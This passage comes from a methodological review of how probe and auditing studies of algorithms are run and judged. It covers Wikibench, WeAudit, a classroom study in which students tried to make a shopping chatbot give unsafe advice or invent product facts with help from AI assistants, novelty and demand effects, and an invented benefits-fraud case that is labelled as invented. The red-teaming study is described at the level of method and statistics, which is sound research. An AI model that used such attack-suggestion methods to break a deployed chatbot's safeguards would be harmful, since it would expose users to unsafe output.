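Kuo and colleagues also compared Wikibench's labels with those volunteers had given 90 edits under the earlier system, and the two differed on 33. Five other editors then relabelled those 33 through ordinary Wikipedia discussion, and their decisions tended to match Wikibench's. This suggests that group labels are closer than the earlier ones to what other editors would accept. But the five also reached their decisions by discussion, which may partly explain the match, and 33 edits is a small sample.

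The choice of labels changed which model looked better. Kuo and colleagues measured how often each model ranks a damaging edit above a harmless one. ORES scored 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79, but Revert Risk had scored higher when developers counted reverted edits as bad. In one case, Revert Risk wrongly flagged an edit that removed vandalism. It had correctly predicted a revert, because the vandal kept undoing the repair. These findings may be the preliminary results that Halfaker mentioned on the mailing list in 2023. They are based on edits that twelve people came across while patrolling, and the participants added a notice that the data were not a representative sample.

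Deference may also explain some of the agreement in Wikibench. Everyone could see who had given each label, and one participant worried that "the small guys will follow" the big ones. Another, who had patrolled for years, was glad to hear why "someone more experienced" had reached a different conclusion. Researchers cannot tell from a changed label whether the argument or the other person's standing changed the participant's mind. They could find out more by hiding names until everyone had given a first label.

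### Where people start

Patrollers come across errors as they work, but someone auditing an unfamiliar system has to think of something to test. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *WeAudit* with 45 students at an American university. The students looked for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written prompts. After a ten-minute introduction to bias in such programs, they worked alone for 40 minutes. They could then continue on a discussion forum for three weeks.

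The tool could show the pictures from two prompts side by side. It also offered examples from expert audits, showed which topics other students had reported on, and had a form for submitting reports. The students submitted 164 reports, and they took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first. One student called this the "cold start problem".

Many students got past this difficulty by starting from an example. One viewed an example comparing professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then immediately reported on professional and unprofessional head shots. Students who viewed more examples reported more problems per prompt, a strong correlation (r = 0.77). This doesn't prove that the examples made them better auditors, because anyone who copies a test known to work will need fewer attempts.

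Comparison helped people notice problems. About three-quarters of the reports compared two prompts. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they looked at those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Comparison also helped the Italian editors, who found the fault with "ha" by grouping similar mistakes.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed examples with AI assistants. They asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, for instance by getting it to give unsafe advice or invent facts about a product. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three assistants. One assistant suggested messages to send, another looked for failures in the conversation, and the third drafted a report. About half the students had the assistants in the first round and the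 rest in the second.

On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts succeeded without the assistants and 14.2% with them. Of the 71 students, 35 had no success in either round. The suggestions gave 24 students ideas they might not have had otherwise, but six said the suggestions had limited them. One noticed that their own later messages "followed a similar style". With the assistants, students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack, up from 2.5. The number of failure types they aimed at hardly changed (2.6 and 2.4), so the assistants mainly gave them new ways to cause the same types of failure.

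Both studies found that examples get people started but also steer them. Examples probably steer people more when time is short. Park and colleagues allowed about as long for a whole round as the average student in the WeAudit study needed to submit one report, and one of Park's participants said they could not think creatively enough in that time to break the chatbot. People who have a week to work on a subject they know well, like the Wikibench editors, may depend on suggestions much less.

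### What people count as a fault

The students in the WeAudit study mostly reported on race and gender. Of the 205 tags they used to show which groups were affected, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Of the 167 tags for the kind of harm, 56% were for stereotyping. These may be the harms students care about most, or the ones easiest to see in a picture. The study's setup may also have influenced them, since the introduction was about bias and the examples came from experts who had been looking for it. The tool also pointed out neglected topics, and 12 students said this had prompted them to look elsewhere, but most of the group tags were still for race or gender.

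The report form asked why the output could be harmful "and to whom". That question suits a stereotype much better than other things many users would consider faults, such as a hand with six fingers. Some students found it hard to answer because they did not know what the pictures were for. One said it would be easier to describe a good result if they knew who would see it. People usually know this in daily life, so the difficulty may come from auditing a program outside its normal use.

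Whether something counts as a fault also depends on who reads the report. Deng and colleagues asked 84 people from a website for paid studies to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why the student had found the output harmful. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the problem but most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspected that these reports came from students whose backgrounds were rare among the checkers. A majority vote would have discarded these reports, which contained the kind of knowledge the audit was meant to collect. The students could not explain their reports to the checkers, whereas the editor in Singapore could explain the copyright problem to the others in Wikibench.

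Deng and colleagues then showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry. The evaluators found the reports useful, especially the explanations of who was harmed, but they had their own ideas of which faults mattered. Several looked for comments in which other students expressed surprise. One explained that developers could use such comments to find and fix what would otherwise cause a stir on Twitter. Deng and colleagues objected that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people who are harmed.

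The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about priorities. One started with the most common failures and another with the most severe. A third put privacy and fairness problems first because their team would have to report even rare cases to their superiors. An auditor's idea of a serious fault may therefore have little effect on what a company fixes.

### Did anyone change their mind?

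Four months after the WeAudit session, Deng and colleagues sent a survey to the 37 students who had agreed to further contact. They report 17 responses, although they count 19 elsewhere in the paper. Fifteen of the 17 said the session had changed their awareness of how generative AI might spread bias or cause harm. About half of the respondents said they had since looked for such problems in AI systems they used.

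The 15 who replied are a third of the original 45, and people who found the session worthwhile were probably more likely to reply. The survey also asked directly whether the session had changed their awareness, which makes "yes" an easy answer. The comments are more informative. One student had previously thought only of deepfakes and misinformation as harms from AI pictures, and now also counted the way such pictures can erase minorities. It is unclear how much of the change came from auditing and how much from the introduction, which covered the same subject. A comparison group that heard only the introduction could have separated the two.

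The Wikibench editors changed their minds about particular edits. One said that in most disputes somebody would admit that the other person had the better argument. In the final interviews, participants compared ten random edits with the predictions of ORES and Revert Risk, and some said this helped them see where the models go wrong. But Kuo and colleagues had not measured participants' opinions of the models beforehand. Park and colleagues asked for opinions only right after the task, so their study cannot show whether any change lasted.

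### How much comes from the tool

The table compares what each tool asked for with what people did on their own initiative.

| Tool | What it asked for | What people did that nobody had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki pages about ORES | Harmless edits that ORES had flagged | Sorted the errors under headings they made up |
| Wikibench | Two labels, a level of confidence, and discussion | Rewrote the definition of "damaging", excluded edits that the public could not see, and wrote a warning about reusing the data |
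| WeAudit | The group affected, the kind of harm, and what a better output would look like | Asked for finer categories, and wanted to know what the pictures were for |
| Park and colleagues' tool | One of eight failure types, a severity rating, and a report | Ignored the suggested messages (21 students) and complained that the software saw failures everywhere |

In the study by Park and colleagues, students had to rate severity, and their ratings show how a form can produce judgements. Working alone, they rated 35 of 248 exchanges "High" or "Critical" but counted only 11 as successful attacks. With the assistants, they gave these ratings to 133 of 310 exchanges and counted 51 successes. So they gave a high severity rating to at least 24 exchanges when working alone, and at least 82 with the assistants, where they did not think the attack had worked. They may have been rating how dangerous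 the request was, or they may have filled in the field only because the form required it.

WeAudit's form has no severity field. Three of the ten practitioners wanted one added. It would have helped them sort the reports, but it would also have led every student to give a rating, including those who had never thought of ranking one stereotype against another.

The assistants also supplied many of the answers. Software flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and in 264 of these the student chose the same failure type as the software. Students submitted 150 of the software's 160 draft reports without changing a word. These reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for the reports students wrote alone. The extra length may not reflect more careful thought, since one student said that they had not spent much time "actually thinking about it".

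The Wikibench editors, by contrast, replaced the definition the researchers gave them. Several things could explain the difference. The editors were experienced volunteers judging edits to their own encyclopedia, while the students were doing a class exercise on a chatbot that nobody used. The editors also labelled each edit themselves, whereas the students could start from a finished answer. Kuo and colleagues had asked for at least three discussions a day, which probably increased debate. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is too early to conclude that experts resist a tool's influence and novices do not.

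The similarities between the studies are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same people designed several of them. Kenneth Holstein is an author of Wikibench, WeAudit and the study by Park and colleagues, which adapted its workflow from WeAudit. Halfaker worked on ORES, Wikibench and ORES-Inspect. If the teams share ideas about what an audit involves, they will tend to build those ideas into their forms and then find them in the results.

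### An auditing tool and a probe about auditing

Both Deng and colleagues and Park and colleagues wanted people to find more faults and report them in a way companies could act on. Researchers who build a probe about auditing want to know what people would look for, how they decide something is wrong, and whether they think checking is their job. They would also ask why a student gave up after staring at the screen for ten minutes, even though that student failed as an auditor.

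Earlier work on a tool called IndieLabel found that people without technical training can lead an audit of a whole system if they have help. According to the summary of this work in *MonitrLLM* (2026), they need help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and presenting it. That is a strong argument for including guidance in an auditing tool, but in a probe the same guidance hides how people would have formed a hypothesis themselves. ORES-Inspect, which Levonian and colleagues designed as both an auditing tool and a probe, has this problem.

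*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) criticises the aims of such tools, arguing that even audits by ordinary users often serve to give developers technical recommendations, and that tests outside real use can miss harms that arise from how a person uses a personalised system. MonitrLLM's designers responded to a similar concern by collecting people's everyday conversations with language models, along with what each person was trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. A user can then call something a failure because it did not help them, even if it fits no list of harms. However, users still have to judge the conversation a success or a failure because the tool requires it.

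Researchers can still learn about attitudes from an auditing tool, especially from what people do when the task leaves them free to choose. During the three weeks on the WeAudit forum, 17 students wrote 62 comments. Nine of them commented frequently, and seven of those nine had submitted only one or two reports. One said they enjoyed the discussion more than the auditing and learned more from it. The tool did not suggest that preference, which matters to anyone who expects users to check AI systems for free.

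The reasons people give for judging an algorithm as they do are better evidence than the ratings they give it. The Basque editors preferred a model with lower test scores, which showed that they did not accept the test as the final measure of quality. When the Dutch Wikipedia first discussed a similar quality model, editors objected that software could not measure what they cared about. They agreed to a trial after learning that the model would use their own quality scale and that each editor could choose whether to see its ratings. Their objection was about who controlled the model as well as how accurate it was, and counting the model's errors would not have recorded it.

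Researchers can also adapt an auditing tool to learn more about its users. As with ORES-Inspect, they should ask for people's own ideas first and record the attempts people abandon. The students in the WeAudit study tried about five sets of prompts for every report, so the reports leave out most of what they suspected. To test how much a severity field leads people to mention seriousness, researchers could give half the participants a form without one and count how many still mention it.

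## What goes wrong and how to judge a finished study

If a form requires a severity rating, users will supply one whether or not they think in terms of severity. Probe studies can create the findings they report in several other ways, and readers can often spot these in the published paper.

### Novelty that wears off

People use a tool more, and like it more, while it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, measured the effect of the word "new" by itself. They gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in their looks and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the product labelled "new", and they rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher. Their performance changed less, though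 they missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. People's general attitude to new technology did not protect their judgements from the label's effect.

Nobody can say in general how long novelty lasts. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which interest in a task fell after the second session with a chatbot. In *An Exploratory Study of Mobile Computing Use by Knowledge Workers*, people used their new mobile devices most in the first 7 to 10 weeks, longer than most probe studies last. Early results can even be the opposite of later ones. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), YouTube found that people watched 0.5% less three weeks after it began to demote "trashy" videos, but after three months they watched more than a comparison group.

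A good first impression isn't always due to novelty, and a one-session trial can even underrate a tool. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) studied an AI tool that helps scientists write the opening tweet of a thread about their subject. An earlier study had found the tool helpful, but only in a single 60-minute session with ten people. Long and colleagues had 12 people use a version of it ten times over three weeks. Participants needed about four sessions to get used to it, and then rated it 12.1% more useful than before, mainly because they had learned to edit the instructions it sent to the language model. The study set the number of sessions, so it does not show that people would have kept using the tool by choice.

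A report that gives only totals for the whole period is the sign of a novelty problem. In *Environmental Interaction*, researchers gave older adults a system that invited them to stand up from a chair twice instead of once. After four weeks, one couple said they had "continued to live normally, standing or sitting when [they] wanted to". The log showed that they had largely stopped using the system after the first week, which the interview alone would not have revealed.

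One way to deal with novelty is to report use week by week and say who stopped. *Designing for the Moment* (2026), a 14-day study of one-minute tasks sent to 22 people, does this well. Participants said they had completed 82.5% of the tasks, but the researchers reported that only eight people responded every day, two stopped in the first week and two in the second. They declined to claim that the tasks had changed anyone's behaviour. Another way is to include a settling-in period. In *Evaluating Glanceable Multi-Device Family Health Tracking with Smartwatches and Home Displays* (2026), families wore smartwatches for two weeks before the researchers added the software they wanted to study. This reduces the novelty of the watch but not of the software.

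### Participants who want to please

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, showed men in Bangalore the same video clip on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used a new player she was working on, and asked which clip looked better. Of 200 men, 103 preferred hers, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 among those with a preference. When a foreign interviewer asked auto-rickshaw drivers the question through a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1.

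The researchers then made one clip visibly worse. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When a foreign interviewer said the worse clip was their own, 27 of 50 preferred it. When a local interviewer said the same, 18 of 50 did, so the two interviewers would have reached opposite conclusions about the same product. The experiment took place in one city, and it can't separate the effect of the foreigner's status from that of having a translator present.

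The men's explanations matter even more for probe studies, which depend on participants explaining what they think. One student praised the "better frame rate" of a clip that was identical to the other. Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants really believed the interviewer's version was better and then found reasons. A detailed and sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence that the tool has the quality described.

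Participants also change their behaviour because they know they are in a study. Brown, Reeves and Sherwood (2011), in *Into the Wild*, lent phones with a photo-sharing program to 20 people in four groups, mainly to find out how people behave in trials. Participants described looking for things to photograph because the researchers needed data, and one apologised for not commenting enough. In one group, an enthusiast emailed and texted the others to get them to use the program. A log would have recorded the resulting activity as ordinary use. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) warns that researchers often fail to control for such effects when they measure performance, because they assume the effects influence only opinions.

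*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a test with more than 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. But that test compared groups in an experiment, and politeness that raises every group's answers equally would not affect the difference between them. A probe study usually has one group and an interviewer who helped build the tool, which is much closer to the situation in Bangalore.

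A reader should be suspicious when the tool's builder did the interviews and the main evidence in the report is compliments. Researchers can reduce the problem by having somebody else interview, or by asking about events ("When did you last open it?") before opinions. They can also ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, as the researcher in *Can Humans Detect AI?* did, and then check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently.

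### Volunteers who already care

Recruitment can favour people who are unusually keen on a tool. In the photo-sharing trial, the enthusiast's group joined after one member read about the project in the press and contacted the researchers. Another group of football fans, recruited through friends of a researcher, lost interest after the two matches they had planned to attend. Two groups are too few to show that recruitment made the difference, but a study with only the first group would have given too favourable a picture.

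Dropout can also bias the sample. *CalmReminder* (2026) describes a four-week study of reminders for parents of hyperactive children. Four of the 16 parent–child pairs dropped out, and all four had reported high stress at the start. The remaining pairs were therefore probably less stressed than the original group, so their opinions of the reminders are weak evidence of what the most stressed families would think. The researchers could not have predicted the dropouts from the usage log, because the four pairs had used the system much like everyone else until they left.

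Readers should suspect a skewed sample when a report doesn't say how people heard about the study or how those who left differed from those who stayed. Researchers should ask people about their views at sign-up and recruit some who are indifferent. A short call to everyone who drops out is also worthwhile, although some won't answer.

### Faults in the tool that look like opinions

A participant who stops using a probe may be objecting to the algorithm or to the interface. The first technology probes had this problem. In the American trial of the messageProbe, Hutchinson and colleagues had only one screen that people could write on directly, and gave it to one set of grandparents. The other two households wrote on a separate tablet while looking at a monitor, and one of them kept the device in the basement. Differences in how much each household wrote may have come partly from the equipment,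 so they are poor evidence of how much each wanted to write.

The same difficulty arose in *Environmental Interaction* with a hand-held part of the system. Its batteries ran down sooner than in testing, and the larger replacement pack made it less comfortable to use. Someone who put it aside after that was not necessarily rejecting the idea of exercise. A report may mistake a device fault for a rejection of the idea if it gives no dates for breakdowns, or quotes people as saying they "gave up on it" without specifying what they gave up on. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a dated list of faults, comparing it with the log, and coding remarks about the device separately from remarks about the algorithm's decisions.

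Even when the tool works, **participants' opinions of it can be mistaken for opinions of the system behind it**. Shalawadi and colleagues built a device that signals web tracking, and participants who lived with it described its alerts as "constant" or "repetitive". They may have been troubled by how often companies track them, or by the device's repeated beeping. If the device had reported the same tracking as a daily total, they might have thought tracking was rare.

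Calling a tool AI can also shape what people think of it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told people that an AI was helping them with a task. The participants got no real help, but the description affected their expectations and performance. A reader should therefore check whether the study draws conclusions about a system that participants never used. Researchers can ask about the tool and the system in separate questions, or give some participants a version with meaningless output, as drug trials use a placebo. If people find the meaningless version just as insightful, the algorithm was not the reason for their praise.

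### A model that changes during the study

A probe that relies on another company's model, as the emotion recognition form did, can change even if the researchers leave it alone. The effect of such a change is hard to separate from everything else that happens over time.

*Steering While It Speaks* (2026) shows that changing a tool during a study can make its use hard to interpret, even when the researcher knows about the change. The author built a tool for altering a spoken news briefing while listening to it, and was the only participant for four weeks. Use dropped when the display changed between the first and second weeks. The drop might have come from the new display or from the novelty wearing off, and the records don't show which. A change can also revive interest. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found novelty effects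 strongest just after people get a technology or after it is modified.

If a report names only the product, and not the model's version and the dates of use, readers cannot check whether the model changed during the study. Researchers should keep to one version where the supplier allows it. Otherwise, they can repeat test inputs, save every output, and analyse the periods before and after any change separately.

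### A prototype called a probe

Some researchers call an unfinished product a probe because the word seems to excuse a rough tool and a small sample. *Environmental Interaction* presents four "probe deployments", but the researchers improved the system between the second and third, removing a floor mat and adding a sleep mode, as they would with a prototype. The fourth consisted of focus groups and interviews in which people looked at screens, small figures and lights that might remind them to stand up. One person complained that an object "makes me feel old", which is useful to a designer. But nobody lived with these objects, so this deployment can't show how people would have felt about them after a month.

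The clearest sign of a prototype mislabelled as a probe is a results section made up of satisfaction scores and planned improvements to the same tool. The label matters less if the evidence fits the claim. Long and colleagues called their writing tool a design probe while testing how useful it was, and their repeated ratings were a reasonable way to test that. Researchers can avoid the problem by describing what participants did and accepting the usual standard for that kind of study.

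### If the tool changes what people think, what has been learned?

Reactivity is more than one failure among others, because it threatens the whole method. The argument against probes is short:

1. Researchers use a probe to learn what people think about a system.
2. Using the probe changes what they think.
3. So the researchers end up describing opinions that they helped to create.

The usual reply is that the change is the finding. A sociological version, which Brown and colleagues attribute to Crabtree, treats a trial as a "breaching experiment", in which researchers disturb a routine on purpose because people notice how they normally do something only when they can't do it that way. Brown and colleagues think this understates what trials can show, since new technology also supports new habits.

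The reply is good only if the researchers know what people thought beforehand, have reason to believe that the tool caused the change, and something similar could happen outside the study. FeedVis met the first condition because its researchers asked participants about the filter before showing it to them. If Facebook had added such a display for everyone, the reactions of the 40 participants would have been a fair first indication of how others would respond.

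*Environmental Interaction* shows how easily the second condition can fail. In the first trial, participants followed the prompts and understood them as strength practice. In the second, two of the three people who had the chair did most of their repetitions in the early morning to get them out of the way. The researchers realised that people in the first trial had learned to value everyday movement from the introductory conversation, and that the system had "inherited that foundation without creating it". The change was real, but a customer who bought the system would not get that conversation.

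The reply excuses a weak design when a report claims to reveal what people thought all along, or when the researchers turn to it only after discovering that they have no earlier record. Readers can ask what result would have counted against the researchers' claim. If greater trust, less trust and no change would all have been "the finding", no result could have, and the reader learns little from the one reported. A reader also learns little when a provocative tool may have given participants the opinion it recorded. A later interview is a partial safeguard, since a view that has vanished after two months was probably a reaction to the session.

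### Checking a probe's findings afterwards

A survey can show how common a view is, provided people can understand the question without using the tool. Suppose several participants in a probe study said they would not know how to challenge a wrong score. Researchers can ask a large sample whether they would know whom to contact, a factual question that people are less likely to answer out of politeness. If the view depends on having seen the system's output, researchers can show one screen from the probe to a random half of the sample and compare the answers. If few people in the other half hold the view, that does not refute the probe's finding, because they may never have had a reason to form it.

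A second deployment shows whether a finding depends on the circumstances of the first. Brown and colleagues told two of their groups that the phone program was for sharing photographs in general, and two that it was for football supporters. The written instructions were identical. The football groups mostly photographed football, and the others photographed home and work. The football groups were already fans, so the description was not the only difference, but anyone who had studied only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the program was for. Brown and colleagues recommend running the same system several times in different ways. They doubt that anyone can repeat a field trial exactly, so a different result the second time shows that something about the people or the introduction matters, not that the first result was wrong.

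A controlled experiment is the best check on a claim about cause, or about behaviour that people can't see in themselves.

### From 12 interviews to a controlled test

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed this last route in *Looks Fine to Me* to study how well people check the work they hand to AI. They started with interviews rather than a probe, but a probe study would lead to an experiment in the same way.

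In one study, researchers asked 12 regular users of generative AI to recall times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. People said they checked less when the stakes were low or the AI had been right several times. Some kept sending messages and approving steps without thinking about the content. One person noticed the problem only when an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize" it was happening.

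That admission is why interviews weren't enough. People can't report lapses they didn't notice. So the researchers had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, knowing in advance where the errors were. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a silent defect, which the check missed. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

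Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Laziness was not the main reason. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required check. The researchers traced what became of these efforts:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
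| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Many just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and five produced evidence of the defect without understanding it.

The experiment only partly supported what the interviewees had said. A visible failure did seem to make people more alert, but briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is no more than a hint. Interviewees had also linked careless checking with tiredness and slouching, but heart and breathing measurements did not differ between the defects people fixed and those they missed. People did spend longer on tasks where they fixed the defect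 (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 where they missed it), though part of the difference must be the time it takes to make the repair.

The experiment itself affected how participants behaved. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 after learning how they had done, and one said the result had made them suspect a trap. They also wore eye-tracking glasses. Another participant, however, said the tasks felt too unimportant to check thoroughly. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and it would be wrong to report that people miss 61% of AI errors. The experiment does show that confidence is a poor guide to how well someone has checked, which is a problem for studies that rely only on interviews.

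### Seven questions, and an invented study

The following study and its numbers are invented. A city uses software to score benefit claims from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud. Researchers build a website where residents can enter a household's details and see a score. They can't get the city's model, so they use a language model hosted by an outside company to imitate it. The study runs for four weeks with 12 residents. All of them use the site in the first week, but only four use it after that. The researchers interview nine people at the end, and eight call the score unfair. The report concludes that residents distrust the city's fraud score.

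| Question for the reader | What the invented report contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part, and how did they hear of it? | Readers of a benefits advice group's newsletter | Many probably distrusted the score already |
| What did they think beforehand? | Nothing | Nobody can tell whether the tool changed their minds |
| Who stopped, when and why? | Eight stopped after week one, five of them during a two-day breakdown; the researchers never reached three of the eight | Some may have left because of the fault |
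| Who did the interviews? | The person who built the site | Participants may have said what they thought was wanted |
| Did the tool stay the same? | The same test household scored 38 on day 3 and 61 on day 17 | Early and late users judged different models |
| Did people judge the real system? | No, an imitation of it | "The city's score" is the wrong name for what they found unfair |
| Has anyone checked the findings another way? | No | The conclusion is still a hypothesis |

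Having only four users left doesn't show that the site failed, because a resident who has seen the score may have no reason to come back. Suppose the log shows that three of the four entered dozens of different households, and they explain in interviews that they are volunteer advisers who were trying out their clients' situations. They would then be the most informative people in the study, but also the least typical. Even if the 12 were a random sample, four remaining users would be compatible with anything from 14% to 61% of residents continuing to use the site.

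Two advisers in the report noticed that the score jumped whenever they entered a recent change of address, and one pointed out that people who leave a violent partner often move at short notice. The adviser knew this from work, not from the tool, so it would be worth following up even if the imitation model were entirely wrong about addresses. The city can check whether its own software raises the scores of people who have just moved, and how many of the recent movers it flagged had done nothing wrong. A survey of claimants, sampled from the city's records and not through a newsletter, could then find out how many have moved in the past year and whether they would know how to challenge a decision.
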